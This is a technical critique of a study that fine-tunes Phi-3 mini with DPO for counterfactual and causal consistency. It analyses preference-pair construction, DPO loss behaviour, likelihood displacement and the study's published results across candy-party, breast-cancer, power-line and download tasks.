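| Counterfactual only / both wrong | 4 | Tie, no pair | Counterfactual only |

The rules agree on 27 pairs. The consistency score adds six more and leaves out four that a simple count of right answers would include. So in this example, more than four fifths of the consistency training data would be the same if pairs were chosen by that count.

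In 24 of the 33 pairs, the preferred dialogue has the right factual answer and the rejected one has the wrong factual answer. In the other nine, both factual answers are right and the counterfactual answer determines which dialogue is preferred. The correctness target has 24 factual pairs and 25 counterfactual pairs. Moving to the consistency target therefore keeps all the factual comparisons and drops almost two thirds of the purely counterfactual ones, which is surprising for a method meant to improve counterfactual reasoning.

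In general, if f of ten dialogues have a right factual answer and b have both answers right, the consistency target gives f × (10 − f) + b × (f − b) pairs. The maximum is 33, which the example reaches. Over 100 contexts, each target uses 2,000 sampled answers, which can yield up to 5,000 pairs under the correctness target but at most 3,300 under the consistency target. Each dialogue pair is longer, though, because it contains two answers on each side.

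In the six pairs that only the consistency score produces, the rejected dialogue contains the right counterfactual answer and the preferred one contains the wrong answer. DPO treats each dialogue as a whole, so these pairs train the model against a right answer because the answer before it was wrong. The remedy in *Mask-DPO* would train only on the right answers in preferred dialogues and the wrong answers in rejected ones, but this would again score each answer by its own correctness and remove most of what distinguishes the consistency target.

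DPO also doesn't use the size of the difference in score. It treats a pair of dialogues scored 4 and 2 the same as a pair scored 4 and 3. Any other scores that put the dialogues in the same order, such as 100, 1, 0 and 0, would produce the same file of preference pairs.

### Questions that give no pairs

A preference pair needs a better and a worse answer. Under the correctness target, a question therefore yields no pairs if the model gets it right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Dialogues also yield no pairs when they all have the same score.

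Losing the questions that the model always gets right does little harm, but the ones it always gets wrong are where it most needs training. Suppose the model consistently overlooks the rule that Dave is happy whenever Anna and Bill both are. At our party it will always say that Dave is unhappy, so the correctness target will produce no factual pair to correct it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this gap, since it supplies a written answer to every question.

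The consistency target can miss more of the variation among answers. When all ten factual answers are wrong, every dialogue scores 2, and the context gives no pairs even if the counterfactual answers vary. The correctness target could still get up to 25 counterfactual pairs from the same context. Both targets give the same number of pairs when all ten factual answers are right, because only the counterfactual answers can then differ.

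When a model is fairly good, many questions yield no pairs because all its sampled answers are right. If it is right nine times in ten, about 35% of questions will have no wrong answer among ten samples. When Pang and colleagues trained a model on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from around 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the improved model no longer gave wrong answers to many questions. They raised the temperature in later rounds, hoping to get more wrong answers. For maths problems that the model never solved, they added the dataset's human-written solution to the right answers.

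Hüyük and colleagues didn't add the written answers from their supervised runs to their preference data. Doing so would have been easy, but it would have brought back the dependence on another model that preference training was supposed to avoid.

### Lucky guesses

Both targets score only the final yes or no. A model that guesses at random will answer each question correctly half the time and will get both right in a quarter of its dialogues, which then receive the top score. A dialogue that applies every rule properly but makes an error at the last step can rank below one of these lucky guesses.

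Guessing also produces many preference pairs. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, ten sampled answers yield an expected 90 × p × (1 − p) pairs. That is 22.5 pairs when the model guesses at random between two options and about 8 when it is right nine times in ten. The pairs therefore come disproportionately from questions where a correct answer is the weakest evidence of how the model reached it.

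Pang and colleagues discuss this problem for ARC, where most questions have four options and a guess is right about a quarter of the time. Their model's accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 86.7% over three rounds, and they conclude that the method seems robust to the noise. This is somewhat reassuring, but a guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, and their model had to write out its reasoning, while Phi-3 mini was told to be concise.

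Shortcuts that are right more often than not are probably a greater danger than pure luck, because training will reward them on balance. Luck should largely average out, since over many contexts a way of answering that is right only by chance will be preferred about as often as it is rejected. In the problem about Carla's download, the right counterfactual answer is usually "yes", so "yes" will be the preferred answer for most counterfactual questions that give any pairs. In the candy party problem, a model can answer the counterfactual question by repeating its factual answer and be right more often than not. The dialogue format makes this especially easy, because the factual answer is already in the dialogue.

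The four labels offer no protection, because the program computes them from the same two words. The consistency target requires two right answers for the top score, which makes that score harder to reach by luck, but a simple count of right answers would have the same requirement.

### A new score and a new format at once

The main comparison between the two targets sets a training run on correctness pairs from factual and counterfactual questions against a run on consistency pairs. The runs differ in format as well as in the rule for preferring answers, with separate conversations in the first and a single dialogue in the second.

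The dialogue format could affect the results whatever the scoring rule. In a dialogue, the model answers the counterfactual question with its factual answer in context, and DPO raises or lowers the probability of the two answers together, which might help the model relate them. But Hüyük and colleagues define their error and inconsistency rates using answers to separate questions. If they also ran the tests that way, training on dialogues could be a handicap because the model would face an unfamiliar format.

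The published runs include supervised and preference training on factual questions only, on counterfactual questions only, and on both, plus the consistency run. None scores the joint dialogue by the number of correct answers. Such a run would have needed no new sampling, since a program could have rescored the same dialogues. In the ten-dialogue example, rescoring would have removed six pairs and added four.

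The missing run is also relevant to Hüyük and colleagues' criticism of earlier work on factuality. They argue that a reward with only two values, right and wrong, is too coarse for a target like causal consistency. But a simple count has three levels (0, 1 and 2), and so does the consistency score, which is always 2, 3 or 4. If the consistency run does better than the correctness run, the cause could be the finer reward, the dialogue format or the order in which the labels rank half-right dialogues, and only that order is specific to causal consistency.

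## What DPO learns from the two kinds of pair

DPO applies the same loss to both kinds of pair, so what the model learns from each depends on how the loss treats labels, wrong answers inside preferred dialogues, and pairs the model already ranks correctly.

### The loss and one update

Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues define an implied reward for each answer and a loss for each pair:

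- implied reward r(y) = β × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]
- loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An answer's implied reward is positive if the answer has become more probable since training began. β controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives its usual range as 0.03 to 0.1.

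Each update moves the model's parameters in this direction:

β × σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred)) × [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The σ term is the weight described in the background section, and it shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly.

Suppose a model can only answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether Dave is happy, and says "Yes" 60% of the time. Before training, both implied rewards are zero, so the weight on the pair's gradient is one half. With β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, one update on a pair that prefers "Yes" raises its probability to 62.4%. The weight for the next update is 0.4975, only slightly lower. It would fall to 0.1 only after the odds of "Yes" had grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. At the usual settings, then, training on a pair keeps changing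 the model long after it has learned to rank the two answers.

### Does DPO maximise the score?

Hüyük and colleagues write that running DPO on pairs ranked by a reward is "equivalent to maximizing that reward function", and cite Rafailov and colleagues. If so, the correctness run would minimise the average error rate and the consistency run would minimise the average inconsistency rate. The derivation they rely on goes like this:

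1. Start from the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.
2. The best model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(reward/β).
3. Rearranged, this says that the reward equals the implied reward plus a constant, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt.
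4. Assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is σ(difference in reward). The constant then cancels.
5. Find the model that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the DPO loss.

Even if every step holds, DPO maximises the reward minus a penalty. The bigger problem is step 4, which assumes noisy labels. Under Bradley-Terry, a dialogue with a consistency score of 4 would beat a dialogue scored 3 in 73% of comparisons and a dialogue scored 2 in 88%. DPO can learn the size of the gap between two scores only from how often the higher-scored dialogue loses. In Hüyük and colleagues' data it never loses, so the pairs show only the order of the scores.

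A small example shows that the equivalence fails. The consistency score is 4 when both answers are right, 3 when only the factual answer is right, and 2 when the factual answer is wrong. One model gets both answers right in 60% of its dialogues and the factual answer wrong in the other 40%, so it averages 3.2. A second model always gets only the factual answer right, so it averages 3. Changing the lowest score from 2 to 0 lowers the first model's average to 2.4, below the second's. Both versions of the score produce the same preference pairs, so DPO can't be maximising both.

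The claim is less of a problem for the correctness target. Correctness scores take only two values, so only their order matters, and the model with more right answers scores higher however large the gap between right and wrong. Even so, DPO doesn't quite minimise the average error rate, because questions that supply more pairs count for more.

A developer could make the derivation valid by drawing the labels at random with Bradley-Terry odds. In the example with ten dialogues, this would require deliberately mislabelling two or three of the nine pairs that compare a fully right dialogue with one where only the factual answer is right.

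Both scores are also highest when a model gets every answer right, so the choice of target matters only for a model that falls short of that, like Phi-3 mini.

### Labels without noise

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label that never varies implies an infinite gap in reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that when each pair has one certain label, the model therefore overfits however heavily the developer weights the KL penalty. The argument goes back to Azar and colleagues (2023). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises it as follows: the separate reward model in the older method also restrained training, and without it DPO may end up giving the same answer every time. The supporting experiment, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision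 Tasks* (2024), was a synthetic bandit problem, a simple choice among a few options, so it doesn't show how serious the effect is in a language model.

Pan and colleagues give a formula for where DPO ends up if training runs to its optimum:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [frequency of y among preferred answers / frequency of y among rejected answers]^(1/β)

They assume that preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, which alone gives the labels the Bradley-Terry form, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward, although they say that this doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Under the correctness target, a right answer is never rejected, so the ratio is infinite and all the probability goes to right answers, whatever the value of β.

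*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives where rejected answers should ideally come from for DPO to stop short of that, when the preferred answers come from the reference model. If the reference model is right 60% of the time, β is 0.1, and the developer wants 99% accuracy, the rejected answers should be right about half the time. The labels would then favour right answers only slightly, far less than they would if a program rejected every wrong answer and no right one.

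Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). It divides the current odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by the odds at the start of training, takes the log, and penalises the squared distance of that log from 1/(2β). With β at 0.1 the target is 5, which means multiplying the odds by 148. Our model would go from 60% to 99.6%, and any further rise would increase the loss.

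The consistency target has three levels, and IPO can't meet its target gap for every pair of levels. The target is 5 between top and middle, between middle and bottom, and between top and bottom, but the first two gaps must add up to the third. For the 33 pairs in the ten-dialogue example, the best compromise is a gap of 3 between top and middle and 3.5 between middle and bottom. These gaps depend on how many dialogues happened to fall into each group. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study this kind of dependence because IPO's solution separates the influence of the sampled answers from that of the reference model. IPO therefore restores some restraint on the gaps, but not the size of the scores.

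Treating labels as certain isn't obviously bad here. When one person prefers one summary to another, treating that preference as certain overstates what anyone knows. But when the rules of a puzzle make Dave happy, "Yes" is always better than "No", and we want the model to answer "Yes" every time. The risk is that training also changes other things, such as the wording of answers and the model's behaviour on other questions, with little to limit those changes. β would still affect how fast they happen. In describing their experiments, Hüyük and colleagues give the numbers of contexts, answers and repetitions, but not β.

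### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Both losses depend only on how the probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to each other. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO therefore controls the ratio between the answers but not how close either stays to the reference model. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a strong version of this objection for a case with three possible answers, where the training data compares only the first two. The third answer can take almost any share of the probability without changing the IPO loss, and the KL divergence from the reference model has no upper limit.

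The preferred answer can become less likely even as the DPO loss falls. For example, a preferred and a rejected answer might each start with a probability of 2%. If training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 with β at 0.1. The 2.9 percentage points of probability that the two answers lost have gone to answers outside the pair.

This couldn't happen if "Yes" and "No" were the only possible outputs, because one would have to become more likely as the other became less likely. But real answers are sentences, and a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so making one sentence less likely tends to make similar sentences less likely too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and finds it when the preferred and rejected answers are similar. In the worst cases, probability moved from the preferred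 answers to answers with the opposite meaning, and training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less safe. The paper introduces a score for how similar two answers are in the model's internal representations, and shows that removing the pairs whose answers are most similar can prevent these failures.

Answers about the candy party are very similar. For example, "Yes, Dave is happy" and "No, Dave is not happy" differ by two words. Removing the most similar pairs would be awkward here because these pairs isolate the yes or no, and the remaining pairs would differ more in length and explanation. Hüyük and colleagues report error rates but not the probabilities of their training answers, so we can't tell from their results whether displacement occurred. Their classifier would also hide some of it, because it labels even odd sentences as yes or no.

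The extra term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO for maths problems is a natural remedy. In its simplest form, it adds the negative log probability of the preferred answer to the loss. In the example above, halving that probability would raise the extra term by 0.69 but lower the DPO loss by only 0.11. With a weight above about 0.16 on the extra term, the total loss would rise, so training would not favour that change.

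The remedy suits the correctness target better, because every preferred answer under that target is right and should become more probable. Under the consistency target, 12 of the 33 preferred dialogues in our example contain a wrong counterfactual answer, because they only had to score higher than dialogues with a wrong factual answer. The extra term would make those wrong counterfactual answers more probable too. A developer could avoid this by applying the term only to dialogues with the top score.

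### One label for two answers

The probability of a dialogue is the probability of the factual answer multiplied by the probability of the counterfactual answer that follows it. Its implied reward is therefore the sum of one term for each answer. But each preference pair has only one label and one weight, so DPO cannot determine which answer led to the label.

This analysis assumes that the loss includes the words of both answers. Hüyük and colleagues don't say whether it does, but their notation suggests so, because it ranks one pair of answers above another. If the software counted only the last answer, the factual answers would also get no direct training, even though 24 of the 33 pairs in the example exist because the factual answers differ.

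In the other nine pairs, both factual answers are right and only the counterfactual answers differ in correctness. If the factual answers have identical wording, their contributions cancel and the update acts only on the counterfactual answers. If one dialogue begins "Yes" and the other "Yes, Dave is happy", they don't cancel, and the update also favours one right wording over the other. This effect should mostly average out over many pairs, and the instruction to be concise probably makes identical wordings common.

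Pairs with different factual answers have a less obvious effect. The next table shows how often the 33 consistency pairs push each counterfactual answer up or down, with the same counts for the 31 pairs obtained by simply counting right answers.

| Counterfactual answer | Consistency score: up / down | Simple count: up / down |
|---|---|---|
| Right, after a right factual answer | 21 / 0 | 21 / 0 |
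| Wrong, after a right factual answer | 12 / 9 | 6 / 9 |
| Right, after a wrong factual answer | 0 / 12 | 4 / 6 |
| Wrong, after a wrong factual answer | 0 / 12 | 0 / 16 |

When the factual answer is right, the consistency score pushes a wrong counterfactual answer up more often than down. While the pairs' weights are all still close to one half, the net effect is 21 pushes up for the right counterfactual answer and 3 for the wrong one. This works like supervised training on 24 written answers, 21 of them right, so it moves the model from 50% right towards 87.5% and then holds it there. The simple count sets no such limit, because on balance it pushes the wrong answer down. The correctness target sets no such limit either, because its 25 counterfactual pairs always raise the right answer and lower the wrong one.

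The limit is temporary. As the model learns the factual answer, it ranks the 24 mixed pairs correctly, their weights shrink, and the nine purely counterfactual pairs come to dominate the gradient. With a small β this could take a long time, as the first numerical example suggests. After a wrong factual answer, the consistency pairs push the right and wrong counterfactual answers down equally often, so at the start they give the model no signal about which to choose.

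This calculation assumes that training can adjust each yes or no separately. In Phi-3 mini, every update also affects other answers and other parties, and practice at one kind of question may help with another. The counts show which way the pairs push the answers, but a real model may respond differently.

### Better pairs

Developers have long disagreed about whether the two answers in a pair should differ a lot or a little in quality. Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using general requests from two public datasets. For each request, they had five answers that a reward model had scored at different levels of quality, and they built training sets that varied the preferred and rejected answers separately. They mainly measured results with AlpacaEval 2, which scores a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed competitor.

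The quality of the preferred answer clearly mattered more than the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers. On the larger dataset, improving the preferred answer from low to best, with the worst answer always the rejected one, raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best answer was always the preferred one and only the rejected answer varied, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. In a further test with identical preferred answers, widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

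The evidence is weaker for problems with a right answer. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the same improvement in preferred answers raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%, and not steadily. The pairs weren't specifically about maths, so this may be weak evidence about training on right and wrong solutions. Pan and colleagues also prove that, for a model that stores each answer separately, DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. Language models don't store answers separately, so the proof doesn't rule out that training on some prompts improves answers to new ones.

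If the finding about preferred answers carries over, it counts against the consistency target, under which the preferred dialogue is partly wrong in 12 of the 33 pairs. Keeping only the 21 pairs whose preferred dialogue is fully right would avoid this problem, but the consistency score and the simple count agree on all 21, so the remaining data would contain nothing specific to causal consistency.

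A minimum score gap would have a different side effect. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current recipe for general-purpose models in which a judge model scores several answers, and the best and worst form a pair if the best score is high enough. For helpfulness data, the two scores must also differ by at least 2. Applied to the consistency score, that minimum would keep only pairs of 4 against 2. It would drop the nine pairs that differ only in the counterfactual answer, which teach counterfactual reasoning most directly. The recipe also drops pairs in which one answer is more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer a certain length. With answers this short, a pair of "Yes" and a full sentence would be dropped.

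Pan and colleagues also tested fresh samples, which are answers generated by the model during training. Mixing in 10% of pairs with fresh rejected answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Going to 20% did not raise the score further. In another experiment, they kept the preferred answers fixed and drew every rejected answer from the model as it changed. This scored 37.6, close to the 35.8 from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which fits their proof that the two methods are nearly equivalent in this case when β is small.

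Hüyük and colleagues drew all their answers from Phi-3 mini before training, so the samples for both targets start out fresh but become outdated as the model improves. A second round of sampling would probably help the consistency target more. Suppose the model has learned the factual answer at our party but still gets half the counterfactual ones wrong. Only nine pairs in the original file directly address this, and the other 24 involve a mistake the model no longer makes. Ten new dialogues would give 25 pairs, all purely counterfactual, as many as the correctness target had from the start.

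## Results on the cause and effect used in training

Hüyük and colleagues tested both targets on one model and four problems. In the in-domain tests, the fine-tuned model answered questions about the same cause and effect as in training, but in newly drawn contexts, such as new patients.

### The model and the training runs

Every run starts from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 mini and uses 100 contexts per cause-effect relationship. Hüyük and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

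The two main runs are correctness DPO, which trains on separate answers to factual and counterfactual questions, and consistency DPO, which trains on dialogues. Other runs use supervised fine-tuning on both types of question. The rest use supervised fine-tuning or DPO on factual questions only or, for the candy party, on counterfactual questions only.

Runs that train on both types of question get two questions from each context instead of one. For the candy party, Hüyük and colleagues offset this advantage by giving the single-type runs 200 contexts. For the other problems, they gave every run 100 contexts, reasoning that a hospital has a fixed number of patients. They also ran the factual-only versions with twice the contexts as a check. Averaged over all tasks, the extra contexts lowered the error rate of factual-only DPO from 86% to 76% of the untrained model's. Correctness DPO lowered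 it to 53%, so the gain comes mostly from the counterfactual questions rather than the amount of data.

The instruction to be concise leaves the model little room to work through the rules in writing. Hüyük and colleagues didn't test prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, because they see them as a separate improvement that developers could combine with fine-tuning. They may be right, but the results are therefore for a model that answers almost immediately.

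The experiments are also fairly old. Hüyük and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. But the underlying weakness has persisted. In February 2026, *Better Think Thrice*, which shares two researchers with the earlier paper, still described language models as brittle on counterfactual questions.

### Three more problems

The candy party is the simplest problem. The other three use rules from medicine, engineering and school maths.

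**Breast cancer treatment.** Patients fall into four types based on two markers, hormone receptors and a protein called HER2. Those with the most common type always get surgery. For the others, the choice between surgery and therapy (radiotherapy or chemotherapy) depends on whether the tumour is larger than 1 cm and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. A counterfactual question might ask whether Jane would have had therapy if her tumour had been smaller than 1 cm. The rules simplify a real guideline, and the frequencies of the types come from published statistics. The tumour sizes are less realistic, because Hüyük and colleagues draw them from normal distributions that, taken literally, give about 7% of patients a tumour of negative size.

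Three measurements determine the type of fault on a power line. If one of them is close to zero, there is a fault between two lines, and if exactly two are, there is a fault between a line and the ground. The specific fault depends on which measurements are close to zero. The answer key's formulas also count a ground fault when all three are close to zero, although the question says "exactly two". A model that followed the question's wording would lose marks in those cases.

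**A file download.** This problem adapts a question from GSM8K. Carla downloads a file of 50 to 300 GB at 2 GB a minute. If the download is still running after 100 minutes, Windows forces a restart, which takes 10 to 30 minutes. There are three tasks:

- size → time: would doubling the file make the download take more than 120 minutes?
- size → restart: would doubling the file cause a restart?
- restart → time: does the restart push the download over 120 minutes?

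Hüyük and colleagues also asked the untrained Phi-3 mini to translate each problem into equations, with the candy party as a worked example. It got the specific fault types right but left out the two general categories. For breast cancer, it defined several variables twice in incompatible ways. For the download, it assumed that a restart always happens, which makes it impossible to ask what would happen without one.

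### The candy party

Hüyük and colleagues plot three measures for the puzzle: the factual error rate, the counterfactual error rate and the sufficiency inconsistency rate, which is the rate of wrong verdicts on whether Anna's happiness would have been sufficient for Dave's.

In both supervised training and DPO, training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that type but did not improve sufficiency judgements. Correctness DPO reduced both error rates, especially the counterfactual one, and improved sufficiency to a lesser degree. Supervised training on both types improved sufficiency and factual answers but not counterfactual ones. Only consistency DPO substantially improved all three.

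This is the best result for the consistency target, but it covers only a quarter of parties. Sufficiency only comes up when Anna is unhappy, which means she got 1, 2 or 3 candies. The plots don't include the necessity inconsistency rate, which covers the other three quarters. Hüyük and colleagues chose sufficiency because they considered Anna's happiness more sufficient than necessary for Dave's, but it is slightly more necessary than sufficient, as shown in the measurement section.

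The narrow coverage also explains how supervised training could improve sufficiency without improving counterfactual answers overall. The counterfactual error rate is measured over all parties, so a model can improve on the quarter of parties where Anna is unhappy while staying the same or getting worse on the rest.

### The other five tasks

For the remaining problems there are exact figures. Each cell gives the average error rate, then the average inconsistency rate, in percent.

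| Task | Before training | Supervised, both types | Correctness DPO | Consistency DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.3 / 17.1 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 10.6 / 7.3 | 7.4 / 5.6 |
| Power line | 21.8 / 14.5 | 3.9 / 2.3 | 21.9 / 12.3 | 15.3 / 8.7 |
| Size → time | 36.8 / 27.4 | 18.3 / 13.9 | 20.5 / 13.4 | 27.8 / 18.0 |
| Size → restart | 50.7 / 31.5 | 38.7 / 27.3 | 12.0 / 9.1 | 12.6 / 10.3 |
| Restart → time | 53.1 / 31.8 | 34.1 / 19.9 | 23.4 / 15.3 | 21.0 / 13.7 |

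Consistency DPO has fewer errors and fewer wrong causal verdicts than correctness DPO on three of the five tasks, and more of both on the other two. We therefore see no trade-off between accuracy and consistency on any task.

Apart from the halving, the average inconsistency rate differs from the average error rate only in penalizing contexts where the model gets the facts wrong and the counterfactual right. If the consistency target's low ranking of such dialogues had a separate effect, these contexts should become rarer. Calculated from the published rates, their share was almost the same under both targets for breast cancer, at 7.8% and 7.9%. Under consistency DPO it was lower for the power line (4.1% against 5.6%) and restart → time (12.7% against 14.6%), but higher for size → time (16.4% against 12.8%) and size → restart (16.2% against 12.6%). So there is no sign that the ranking had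 its intended effect, beyond changing how many errors the model made.

Hüyük and colleagues summarise the table by dividing each error rate by the untrained model's and averaging the results over the five tasks. Consistency DPO scores 0.48 and correctness DPO 0.53. This average counts the download problem three times. Weighting the three problems equally gives 0.48 and 0.61, so the size of the consistency target's lead depends a good deal on the weighting.

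### Supervised training as a rival

Supervised fine-tuning on both types of question scores 0.42 on the same summary, better than either DPO run. It gets fewer than one answer in a hundred wrong for breast cancer, and makes about a quarter as many errors as consistency DPO for the power line. It also has the lowest average error on size → time, although correctness DPO has a slightly lower inconsistency rate there. This is the only in-domain comparison of the three runs where the best run depends on the measure. The supervised model makes more factual errors and fewer counterfactual ones than correctness DPO, and the inconsistency rate gives factual errors more weight.

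This weakens the case for using preferences at all, since their main advantage was that they need no written answers from a stronger model. But both DPO targets need an answer key, and here the key already supplies the most important word. Phi-3 mini could probably have written the rest of the sentence itself, without Llama 3 8B.

Supervised training did badly on the other two download tasks. On size → restart, it got 38.7% of answers wrong, about three times as many as either DPO run. On restart → time, it was wrong slightly more often than a model that always answered "no", which would be wrong about 32% of the time. Perhaps this is because supervised training saw less data. It saw one answer to each question, while DPO could see up to 25 pairs, and a model that is guessing produces close to that many. Nobody tested this explanation, for example by running supervised training on several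 right answers to each question.

### Factual and counterfactual errors

The averages hide some odd results. The next table gives the factual error rate, then the counterfactual error rate.

| Task | Before training | Correctness DPO | Consistency DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 23.6 / 28.9 | 12.5 / 8.7 | 9.6 / 5.2 |
| Power line | 16.4 / 27.1 | 10.2 / 33.5 | 7.6 / 23.0 |
| Size → time | 47.4 / 26.3 | 14.1 / 26.9 | 19.4 / 36.1 |
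| Size → restart | 50.3 / 51.1 | 15.4 / 8.6 | 17.1 / 8.1 |
| Restart → time | 47.4 / 58.8 | 24.3 / 22.4 | 21.0 / 20.9 |

On the power line, correctness DPO made the model worse at the counterfactual questions it had trained on, which cancelled out its progress on factual ones. DPO on factual questions alone did better, with an average error of 17.5%. Consistency DPO's advantage here is therefore partly due to correctness DPO's failure to improve on the untrained model.

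On size → time, neither target improved the counterfactual answers, and consistency DPO made them clearly worse. A model that always answered "yes" would get only about 21% of these questions wrong, and both DPO runs did worse than that. So neither model learned to always answer "yes", a shortcut that training might have rewarded (see the section on building pairs).

There is little sign that the consistency target favours factual answers, although the pair counts in the earlier sections also suggested it would. Where consistency DPO did better overall, it improved both types of answer, and on size → restart it made slightly more factual errors and slightly fewer counterfactual ones. The pair counts came from one imagined set of ten dialogues, so it isn't very surprising that a real model behaved differently.

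### How far the five repeats differ

The published table gives an unlabelled measure of the spread over the five repeats in brackets after each rate. The bracketed numbers can't be standard deviations. For correctness DPO on size → time, they are 0.10 for factual errors, 1.71 for counterfactual errors and 0.32 for the average of the two rates. If the first two were standard deviations, the third would have to be at least 0.8. The numbers are consistent with variances, which are squared standard deviations.

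The significance of these differences depends heavily on the unit of the variances. If the variances are in squared percentage points, the average error for breast cancer has a standard deviation of 1.8 points under correctness DPO and 0.7 under consistency DPO. Four of the five differences between the targets would then be well beyond chance, while the 0.6-point gap on size → restart would be too small to distinguish from chance.

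But the variances could also be those of fractions between 0 and 1, multiplied by 100 like the rates. The standard deviations would then be ten times as large, 18 and 7 points, and only the size → time difference, where correctness DPO does better, would be more than twice its standard error.

The spread may not be ordinary noise. For correctness DPO on breast cancer, the brackets imply that factual and counterfactual error rates rose and fell together almost perfectly across the repeats. One failed run out of five would produce this pattern. On the second reading of the units, the numbers fit one run with about half the factual answers wrong and four runs with an average error below 3%. In that case, correctness DPO usually did much better than its 10.6% average suggests, and the consistency target won only because of a single bad run. The consistency average may also include a bad run.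 Publishing the five individual results would settle this. Until then, three wins out of five is weak evidence that either target is better.

### Do the errors coincide?

The imagined Causally Consistent model always gets its two answers both right or both wrong. If the consistency target pushes a real model towards it, the real model's errors should coincide more often, not just become rarer.

We can recover how often both answers are wrong from the published rates:

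both wrong = counterfactual error rate − sum of the four inconsistency rates + 2 × factual error rate

For correctness DPO on breast cancer, this is 8.74 − 29.04 + 25.06, or 4.8%. If the two errors were independent, both answers would be wrong in 12.53% × 8.74% of contexts, or 1.1%. The table shows the same calculations for every task, in percent, and the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

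| Task | Correctness: both wrong | If independent | Correlation | Consistency: both wrong | If independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Power line | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.09 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Size → time | 1.3 | 3.8 | −0.16 | 3.0 | 7.0 | −0.21 |
| Size → restart | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.04 |
| Restart → time | 9.7 | 5.4 | 0.24 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.23 |

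The correlation is higher under consistency DPO only for the power line. It is about the same on restart → time and lower on the other three tasks. So where the consistency target helped, it mostly made errors less frequent. On size → restart, the model made about as many errors under both targets, but consistency DPO spread them over more contexts, which is the opposite of what the imagined model does.

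The high correlation for correctness DPO on breast cancer may not reflect individual patients. If one of the five runs failed, it would contain many factual and counterfactual errors, and averaging the runs would make the two kinds of error look linked. On the second reading of the units, such a failure would explain most of the gap between 1.1% and 4.8%.

The download tasks show how the structure of a problem can produce such correlations without coordination between answers. On size → time, the factual answer changes from no to yes at a little over 200 GB, and the counterfactual answer changes at a little over 100 GB because the counterfactual doubles the file size. If a model mainly makes mistakes near each threshold, its factual and counterfactual mistakes will affect different files, and the correlation will be negative.

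The opposite happens on restart → time. Only files of at least 200 GB, which make up 40% of files, trigger a restart, and nearly all of consistency DPO's factual errors fall in this group. Within it, the model gets about half the factual questions and about two fifths of the counterfactual ones wrong. If these errors were independent within the group, both answers would be wrong in about 8% of all contexts. This matches the model's actual rate, so it can be explained by large files being harder for both questions.

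Hüyük and colleagues' tests make it hard to detect whether a model coordinates its answers. They define the estimated outcomes using separate questions, and they don't say how they match factual answers with counterfactual ones to compute the labels. Whichever way they match them, two answers sampled in separate conversations can be wrong together more often than chance only because some contexts are harder than others or because some runs went worse. A model could have learned in training to make its second answer fit its first, but it couldn't do so in this test. Asking both questions in one dialogue, as in the consistency training data, would test that skill more fairly.

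## Results on causes and effects not used in training

A model that does better on new patients may have learned only to answer one question. Hüyük and colleagues therefore also tested the fine-tuned models on causes and effects that hadn't been paired in training. They regard this as the real test because they see reasoning as breaking a problem into parts and combining the parts in new ways.

### Five forms of transfer

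In the table, each arrow points from a cause to an effect. Training on A → B means training on factual questions about B and counterfactual questions that switch A and ask about B.

| Form of transfer | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Same cause | A → C | A → D |
| Same effect | A → D | B → D |
| Inductive | A → B and B → C | A → C |
| Deductive, cause-based | A → B and A → C | B → C |
| Deductive, effect-based | A → C and B → C | A → B |

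The letters can stand for Anna, Bill, Cory and Dave. In the same-cause form, for example, a model might practise on how Anna's mood affects Cory's and then answer questions about how it affects Dave's. For the inductive and deductive forms, Hüyük and colleagues wrote a smaller party with a chain of three guests:

- Anna is happy if she gets at least 5 candies.
- Bill is happy if Anna is happy, or if he gets at least 7.
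- Cory is happy if Bill is happy, or if he gets at least 9.

Another version adds a direct path from Anna to Cory. In that version, Cory needs at least 9 candies of his own unless both of the others are happy.

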